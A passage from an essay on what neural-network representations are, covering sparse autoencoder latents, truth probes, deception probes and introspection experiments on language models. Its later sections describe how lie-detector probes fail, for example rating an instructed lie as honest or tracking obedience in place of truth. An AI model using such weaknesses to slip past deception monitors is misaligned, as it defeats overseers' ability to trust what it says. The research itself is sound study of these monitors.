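Some of the replacement latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggests that large SAEs can combine contents as well as divide them. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example much like the blue eggs and red cubes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length 1. A small SAE could have one latent for each direction, and a blue square would activate two of them at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. An SAE with nine latents could instead have one for each combination of colour and shape. The direction of its blue-square latent would be the sum of the blue and square directions, scaled to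 length 1. This latent could reconstruct the same vector on its own with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training methods that penalise total activation and those that limit how many latents can be active would therefore both favour the nine combined latents, even though the network has six vehicles.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to approximate each direction. It approximated the direction for Albert Einstein with latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that made up a direction, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Leask and colleagues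 concluded that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic, and that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so its decomposition was incomplete. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that Einstein has no vehicle of his own. Several famous scientists were German, and a network must distinguish Einstein from the others to predict "relativity". If later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, we would lose a vehicle by replacing it with its parts.

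### Latents that survive

Recent evidence suggests that splitting is less general than these examples imply. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs.

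Two directions 45 degrees apart would pass this threshold, so matching latents are not necessarily identical. A broad latent might sometimes match one of the narrower latents that it split into. When Peng and colleagues compared how strongly the latents responded to the same texts, instead of their directions, 60 per cent persisted for one model and 66 per cent for the other.

The researchers also found latents that split and then came back. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected nearly all the test inputs beginning with "a". In the SAE with 2,048, the closest equivalent missed most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", each of which now had its own latent. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent returned alongside the narrower ones. The loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest ones did. At least in this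 case, the splitting resulted from a limit the researchers had set, not from anything in the embedding model.

This also suggests that we don't always have to choose between a broad vehicle and several narrow ones. A network might represent both "begins with a" and "begins with ab", just as people can think of something as both food and a potato. But these embedding models don't generate text, so the study doesn't show that a language model like GPT-2 uses either kind of latent to predict the next token.

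### The same data, a different start

The latents depend on the random seed as well as on dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the seed that sets their starting weights. Each latent has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that it uses to rebuild the activation vector. Paulo and Belrose searched for the best one-to-one pairing of latents between the two SAEs, once for each kind of direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

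By this test, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared only 42 per cent of them. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had plausible labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in another SAE was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what a model uses.

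In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed this up by using 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappeared with other seeds. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared nearly every time and about 10 per cent almost never did. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to be active less often and to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. The numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match all differ.

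The individual directions of the unstable latents changed across seeds, but together they occupied much the same subspace of activation space. If different seeds produced different divisions of the same subspace in GPT-2, that subspace may be a better candidate for a vehicle than any direction in it, as with the circles for days of the week.

However, SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when a correct set of directions exists. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

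Stability also depends on the training method. SAEs that penalised total activation had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than SAEs that capped the number of active latents at about the same level. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a modified training method made latents more similar across seeds for Gemma 2 2B. It also warns that the apparent stability of an earlier method came from giving each run the same starting point. Some of the instability therefore comes from how SAEs are trained rather than from the networks they describe.

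An analysis can be stable in some respects even if its latents aren't. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised their causal effects were stayed stable across retrainings of the physics networks. We might therefore be able to trust a claim about how localised such effects are without trusting any particular list of latents.

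### Latents in a network that has learned nothing

Reproducibility would matter less if a good label were enough to show that a latent is a vehicle. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used a language model to label each latent from texts that activated it. They then gave the language model other texts with some words marked, and it predicted from the label whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent.

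In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, particularly in larger models. This can happen because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. But the network has not learned to use that latent, so the latent isn't a vehicle.

Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens, whereas those in random models stayed specific to one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they repeated their experiment on a random version of GPT-2. Very few latents reappeared across seeds, although automatic labels could still score highly. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence than a good label that a latent reflects something the network has learned, though it doesn't show that the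 network uses it.

### Changing the coordinates

All these comparisons of directions rely on cosine similarity, which depends on angles. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows how much angles can change under a transformation that the next layer undoes, like the one Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix of weights W. Take any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect another matrix, D⁻¹, can undo. Now replace h with Dh, and W with WD⁻¹. The result is

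(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the network gives the same output as before for every input.

For example, let D add the second of two activations to the first, so that (p, q) becomes (p + q, q). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were at right angles, become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71, enough to count as a match in the SAE studies. But if the next layer used to read the first activation, it can still recover that value by subtracting the second number from the first. Activations of 3 and 2, for instance, become 5 and 2, and 5 − 2 = 3.

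Cain applied such changes to small image classifiers. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average, although the predictions stayed the same. Roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours remained among its nearest ten. In a network for colour photographs, a stronger distortion changed the nearest neighbour of more than a third of the images.

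This is another reason not to infer from a small angle between two directions that their contents are similar. Changing coordinates also affects Laakso and Cottrell's method, since D can change some distances more than others. It affects SAEs too, because they measure reconstruction error as a distance. An SAE trained on Dh may learn different latents from one trained on h, even though the two versions of the network do the same thing.

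The change leaves other quantities the same. If a layer writes along a direction a and the next layer reads with weights r, the effect of the writing on the reading is the product r·a. After the change, the layer writes along Da and the next layer reads with rD⁻¹, whose product is still r·a. The signs of the similarities that Nanda and colleagues measured in Othello-GPT would also stay the same, though their sizes could change along with the lengths of the vectors.

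Vehicles are real even though we can change coordinates. A trained network has particular weights, and its directions are at particular angles. Applying D produces another network whose vehicles are at different angles but can have the same contents. We can still describe each network's vehicles accurately, as long as we don't treat the angles as part of what the vehicles represent.

Cain suggests either using measures that don't depend on the coordinates or agreeing on standard coordinates, for instance by rescaling activation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. The standard would be a convention, but it would make results easier to compare. Cain changed only one layer at a time and did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their design may restrict which changes are possible.

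### Pragmatism about vehicles

Neuroscientists have a similar problem identifying vehicles in brains. According to Mace, philosophers such as Egan and Shea avoid some of the difficulties in determining content by taking a pragmatic or antirealist view of content while holding that vehicles are real. Mace argues that vehicles have an indeterminacy problem of their own. To show that a pattern of brain activity is more than a product of the measuring method, neuroscientists have to find it again with other tools and in other brains, and to do that they first have to know what makes it the same pattern. When a neuron responds to a picture, for instance, the vehicle could be each electrical spike, the sequence of spikes or their average rate.

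In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace distinguishes cases where a vehicle's boundaries are unclear from cases where several candidates could be the vehicle. If we add one neuron to our description of a group that stores a memory, we might have described the same vehicle better or picked out a new one. It is also unclear whether the vehicles of memory are molecules, synapses or whole groups of neurons. Neuroscientists often deal with this by leaving out detail, for example by describing a group only by the percentage of neurons active in a region. This makes the pattern easier to find again, but it may lump several vehicles together. Mace thinks these problems are a good reason for pragmatism about vehicles. A pragmatist can judge a way of picking out vehicles by how well it serves an investigation, without claiming that it matches the brain's own units.

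Both problems arise for SAEs. The threshold of 0.7 is a conventional boundary, and researchers get different results depending on whether they compare latents by their directions or by the texts that activate them. Neurons, directions, subspaces and clusters are rival candidates for vehicles.

But Mace's argument depends partly on experiments on brains being imprecise, because nobody can change one component while holding all the others fixed. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and change any one of them. Mace also describes the indeterminacy as a gap in our knowledge, which leaves open whether there is a fact to discover. The case for pragmatism is therefore weaker for artificial networks than for brains, though some of it remains, because Paulo and Belrose had complete access to their models and still got different dictionaries.

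### Relations as vehicles

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory rejects the assumption that a network must have only one kind of vehicle. Languages use both words and sentences to represent things, and a network might also use several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Mallory proposes that in language models, both directions and the distances between activation vectors carry content. Mallory also proposes distinguishing what a network stores in its weights from what passes through it as activations.

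The distances matter because of how attention works. An attention head decides how much information to move from one token to another by computing a score from their activation vectors, h₁ and h₂:

score = h₁ᵀMh₂

Here M is a matrix the head has learned. The score depends on how the two vectors are related. If a head gives high scores to pairs in which one word is the subject of the other, the vehicle for "this is the subject of that" could be the relation between the two vectors. An SAE that analyses one vector at a time might never find a latent for it.

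Like Williams, Mallory counts a relation as a vehicle only if some operation in the network exploits it. Some older language models compress the text so far into a single vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. Distances between word vectors in these models may match similarities in meaning, but on this view the match represents nothing.

This condition also helps with the problem that we can change coordinates freely. If we replace every h with Dh, we can adjust M to keep each score the same, although the ordinary distances between vectors may change. If distances are vehicles, we should measure them as the attention head does, using the score that the network itself computes. Cosine similarity is a comparison that researchers make, and it may pick out different words as close.

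If pluralism is true, there can still be a correct set of vehicles, as long as the set can contain more than one kind of vehicle. Pluralism makes completeness harder to achieve, because even a perfect list of directions would leave out the relations.

### How far interventions and replication narrow the choice

A realist about vehicles can accept that different SAEs learn different latents and still hold that some candidates are better than others. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether ablating a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. Replication gives separate evidence, since an accident of training is unlikely to reappear with nearly every seed. Both kinds of evidence support Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents, which recur across seeds and which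 GPT-2's predictions depend on much more than on other latents.

Peng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for realism. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a long list, and that one can recover from the vector which directions were active and how strongly. They also assume that the inputs are varied enough to produce every combination of K directions at many relative strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe all the vectors with fewer than K active directions at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K.

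Their informal example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the scene. The word saves effort until she sees a tree in a field, which she has to call a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". Once she sees enough different scenes, separate words for trees and sidewalks take less effort.

The nine latents for coloured shapes can describe each picture with one active latent instead of two only because colour and shape were always equally strong in that example, so they don't contradict the theorem. If the blue were faint and the square clear, the vector would not lie along the direction for blue squares, and a single latent could no longer reconstruct it. Whether the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how varied its activations are. No body of text contains every combination of concepts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge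 that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

Their experiments give the theory some support. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, does not depend on a random seed as an SAE does, but its results for different collections mostly overlapped by about 1 per cent and never by more than 15 per cent. A method can be repeatable on one dataset and still find directions that are specific to it. Directions that recur across datasets are better candidates for vehicles that belong to the network.

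Even the atomic theory leaves some freedom when one content always accompanies another. Suppose a layer stores food along direction a and potatoes along direction b, and every text about potatoes is also about food. If f and p are the strengths of the two, then for any positive number λ

f·a + p·b = (f + λp)·a + p·(b − λa)

Both sides describe the same vector. The latent for food is active on the same texts in both descriptions, and so is the latent for potatoes, but the direction for potatoes is b on the left and b − λa on the right. If we remove the potatoes by subtracting p·b, food remains at strength f, whereas if we subtract p·(b − λa), it remains at strength f + λp. Both results could be ordinary activations for a text about food, so two researchers could disagree about which direction represents potatoes and still agree about everything the network does.

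## What the distinction changes in claims about truth, lying and introspection

Disagreement about which direction represents potatoes seldom matters if researchers agree about what the network does. It matters more when a direction seems to represent truth, because people hope to use such directions to check what language models say, including on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Whether they can do so depends on what the direction represents.

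### Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, presented evidence that a model's activations reveal whether the statements people give it, and those it generates, are true. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell fed a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and recorded the activation vector at some layer. They then trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from these vectors.

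The experiment showed that the activations carry enough information to classify these statements as true or false. The title makes the stronger claim that the model knows when it is lying. A model that knew this would have to represent what it says as false, but the classifier could have relied on something else that correlated with truth in these datasets.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the datasets contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". They report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negations to a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. One possible explanation is that the content the probes tracked was whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Paris" goes with "capital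 of France" with or without a "not" between them, so a probe that tracked this would be right about most plain statements and wrong about most negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets, including one about the locations of cities and one about the meanings of Spanish words. The truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities. As Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, *Truth is Universal* proposes two truth directions instead of one. The first separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The second is sensitive to polarity, so it separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

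A little algebra shows how this could produce the failures on negation. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general direction and q the polarity-sensitive one, the part of the activation vector that concerns truth is

a = t·g + t·n·q

For affirmative statements this is t(g + q), so a probe trained only on them will find the direction g + q. For negated statements it is t(g − q), and its dot product with the probe's direction is

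t(g − q)·(g + q) = t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

If g and q are equally long, the result is zero for true and false statements alike, and the probe can only guess.

The direction q could represent whether a claim would be true without the "not". The product t·n is 1 for both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", because t and n both change sign. Friedman and Duede remark that a system with a truth direction it used only in some cases would be quite unlike us. The direction seems less strange if it represents the truth of the claim without the "not", since one way to evaluate a negated sentence is to evaluate the claim first and then reverse the answer. Researchers could test this by changing the projection on q in an early layer and checking whether the projection on g reverses in later layers.

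### Finding truth without labels

A probe of this kind needs statements whose truth the researchers already know. Contrast-consistent search is a method that tries to do without them. It takes the activations for a yes-no question answered "yes" and for the same question answered "no", and trains a probe to give each a probability of being correct, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

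The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

A probe that detects truth has a loss of zero, but so does one that picks "yes" whenever the question mentions an animal and "no" whenever it doesn't. For ten questions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to give one answer to each a 1 and the other a 0. All have zero loss, but only one is correct on every question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary properties can satisfy the consistency test, and describes experiments in which unsupervised methods found another prominent property instead of knowledge.

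Many of the 1,024 patterns will have no counterpart in the activations, so there are fewer real rivals. But Herrmann and Levinstein name some that could well have one, such as being true and easy to verify, or being believed by most Westerners.

### When a representation of truth is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

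- Accuracy: what we read from the representation is mostly true, on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the results fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
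- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy and use resemble two of Harding's criteria for representation. Herrmann and Levinstein add coherence and uniformity, which wouldn't make much sense for a property like being a noun. They admit that uniformity is partly for our benefit. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then we would have no single place to look for its beliefs.

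Accuracy alone can't show whether a feature represents truth or something else, such as what most scientists accept, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where the two usually coincide. They can't test it on a claim like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although people would like to know whether models represent such claims as true.

It is difficult to test whether a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect on its answers depends on the model's goal. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If we push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a helpful model might recommend the newspaper. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but the same change would affect its answers differently.

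In a more direct test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, moved the model's activations along their candidate direction, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". According to Friedman and Duede, interventions like this can change whether a model treats a statement as true. Such interventions are good evidence that later layers use the direction, but the direction could still represent that most people would agree with the statement, rather than that it is true. Either content would lead to the answer "True" for the statement about Paris.

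To choose between rivals like these, we need statements on which they differ.

| Rival contents | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True, or commonly believed | Use popular errors that the model gets right | "People use only a tenth of their brains" |
| True, or likely to be asserted | Make the false answer the likelier one | A prompt that rewards wrong answers |
| Commonly believed, or likely to be asserted | Keep the sentence and change the setting | "The Earth is flat" in an encyclopedia and on a flat-earth forum |

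In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the test in the second row. They showed models example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded such answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one. They then measured several probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score wrong answers higher.

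A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements scored 0.982 on Llama 3.3 70B, so it was not just measuring how likely an answer was. It scored only 0.070 in another test, where the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The low score means that the probe nearly always rated the wrong answer as truer.

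Llama may still represent truth despite this result. The researchers chose the probe's direction based on their training data, and it might have been a mixture of the model's directions for truth and for obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. It scored 1.000 on both tests. Llama's activations therefore distinguish right answers from obedient ones, but the earlier probe used the wrong direction.

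As of 2026, there is no consensus that language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede cite, argue that the evidence is unclear on whether models use their representations of truth as the fourth criterion requires. Friedman and Duede add that a model might accept a claim without believing it, a possibility that none of these tests address. A lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. She reasons from it consistently and acts on it, but she might stop if the stakes changed, even if the evidence did not. To tell whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it, we would have to change the practical stakes and the evidence separately.

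### What a lie detector detects

On a common definition, lying is stating something one believes to be false. A lie therefore involves a content and, as Chalmers would point out, an attitude towards it. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether today's leading models have the cognitive states that lying requires. Researchers have still built lie detectors, often by training probes on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour.

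Von Klinski and colleagues tested three deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. For one of them, the model reads the same scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. All of the facts are true, and the probe could classify every case correctly by detecting which instruction the model received. Another learns from short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The third compares the model's activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its direction worked better with the sign reversed, which suggests that it doesn't represent deception.

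Each of these probes might detect deception, the topic of deception, or an instruction to play a part. To separate deception from its topic, we could test the probes on an honest account of a famous fraud. To separate deception from the instruction, we would need to compare true and false answers given under the same instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues created such pairs by giving three models 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, a model playing a conspiracy theorist answered yes, and the same model playing a helpful assistant answered no. Because the two answers came with different instructions, a probe could separate them from the instructions alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the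 conspiracy theorist's instructions.

The table gives the results for Llama. It leaves out the new probe and three older ones that scored below 0.65 even when the instructions differed.

| Probe | Did the instructions or scenario give away the label in training? | Different instructions in the test | Same persona in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | Yes | 0.862 | 0.438 |
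| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Yes | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Zou, honest or untruthful instructions | Yes | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | Yes | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy, paired replies | No | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Marks and Bürger, adapted to chat | No | 0.899 | 0.885 |

A probe that responded only to the instruction to play a part would score both answers about the same in the last column, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's first probe comes close to this, with an AUROC of 0.438. The role-play probe keeps most of its accuracy, so it must also respond to something about the answers. That can't simply be how likely they are or how well they follow the instructions, because under a persona's instructions the false answer is more likely and follows the instructions better.

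Whether a low score counts as a failure depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues define it relative to what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so every false answer by the conspiracy theorist is a lie. They chose this definition for safety, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. But an actor who plays a liar isn't lying to the audience. A probe that represented an intention to mislead could be correct not to flag false answers given in role-play, and it would still score low on this test.

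### Whether a reliable signal is enough

Someone who runs a monitor might not care what its direction represents. A smoke alarm has no concept of fire, but it works if it goes off when there is a fire and not when there isn't. On this view, a deception probe is good if it separates honest from dishonest replies well enough, whatever its content.

This is true as long as the monitor receives only inputs like those in its tests. But a hypothesis about its content helps us predict what it will do with other inputs. In the third column of the table, Cooney's probe scores 0.901, Cundy's 0.906 and the adapted Marks and Bürger probe 0.899, so an engineer judging by reliability alone could have picked any of them. When both answers came with the same persona, Cooney's score fell to 0.328 and the other two hardly changed. Someone who had looked at the training data could have predicted this. Cooney's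 training examples came with instructions to be honest or deceptive, so the probe might have learned to detect the instructions, whereas the other two had to rely on the replies. All four probes marked "Yes" lost at least 0.09, and the two marked "No" lost less than 0.02.

The obedience test also helps predict how lie detectors will behave on new inputs. The older probes all scored below 0.5 on it, except the one whose sign Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed, and that one failed elsewhere. Suppose a shop instructs a model to tell customers that a product is in stock when it isn't. A lie detector that responds mainly to disobedience may rate this lie as honest, even if it is very good at catching lies a model tells against its instructions.

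The content also affects which honest replies trigger false alarms, which can outnumber correct flags if lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of lies and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest replies, and one reply in a thousand is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 95 lies and 999 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. If the detector responds to the topic of deception, the false alarms will mostly come from conversations with people like crime novelists and fraud investigators. The detector's owner can check those conversations separately only if she knows what it responds to.

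A content hypothesis can be wrong too. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe was nearly perfect on the tests for likelihood, obedience and a persona's private beliefs, but scored 0.171 when both answers came with the same persona. It must have tracked something that nobody had thought to test. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues scored 0.976 on the same-persona test in Llama. That is more impressive than its perfect scores on the other tests, because they designed its training data with those rival explanations in mind. They expect it to have weaknesses of its own, and they tested only single exchanges and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

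### Noticing a change and knowing what it is

Another way to learn about a model's internal states is to ask it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can do more than make up plausible answers. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector to the activations while the model read the question and answered.

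Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not lead it to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so they weren't making it agree with everything. The success rate was much the same, at 18 per cent of 50 trials, when Lindsey invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, so it wasn't claiming an injection as an excuse to talk about the injected concept.

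The injected vector is a vehicle that presumably represents bread. To report a thought about bread, the model needs another state that represents something about the first one. Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation, and gives the example of a model that researchers stimulate to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be correct, and the injected state would have caused it, but the model would not have represented anything about that state.

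An urge to say the injected word less easily explains a model's answer to Lindsey's yes-or-no question about whether a concept was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts the argument that a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so it shouldn't by itself make a model say that one took place. This argument covers only the "yes". The model could notice something odd and then say "bread" because the injection made that word likely. Lindsey accepts that the model may recognise only some property of the injected state, for instance that it is unusual, and that the evidence for metacognitive representations is indirect.

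Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that this is what happens. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, leaving out garbled or irrelevant answers.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
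|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9 per cent | 1.3 to 13.9 per cent | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7 per cent | 0.7 to 12.9 per cent | 0 of 50 |

Both models detected injections more often than they could name the concept. About 75 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent connection to the injected concept, whereas a model with partial access to the content might guess "toast" when the vector was for bread. "Apple" was also among the most common answers when a version of Claude Opus 4 with less refusal training reported injections that hadn't happened.

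Lederman and Mahowald also tried to affect naming and noticing separately. When they made the model say the concept word before the question, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and noticing by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen noticed it almost as often, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in one of the later layers. We would expect this if the continuing push towards "bread" produces the word. In another experiment, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen apparently guesses "apple" by default unless the injection has time to override this.

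The models may not really be noticing the injections. For injections at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received one, which suggests that the injection made it say yes to such questions. Even at one of the layers where its answers about itself and other models differed, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. It said yes to Lindsey's question more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the noticing is genuine. The models may also notice more often than they report. In trials where they denied noticing anything, the injection often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed this increase.

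*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that information about which concept the researchers injected remains in a model's internal states after the injection stops. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the information is present, but not that the model recognises it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also describes an experiment in which models that detected injections could not reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the text they were reading. The internal state that leads a model to report an injection might therefore represent only that something is unusual, not that anyone has changed the model's activations. That state would still be useful for detecting that something is unusual, but we couldn't trust the model's explanation of the cause.

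The results don't rule out that models use the content of their states in other ways, and Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to noticing injections. In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for bread before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. A general signal that something is wrong can't easily explain this, because adding an injection to an odd word should make the model more likely to call the word an accident. The model seems to compare its earlier state with the word. It could do so without representing that state as a thought about bread, since an attention head can give a high score to two vectors that match. As Millikan warned, two vehicles can be the same without anything representing that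 they are the same.
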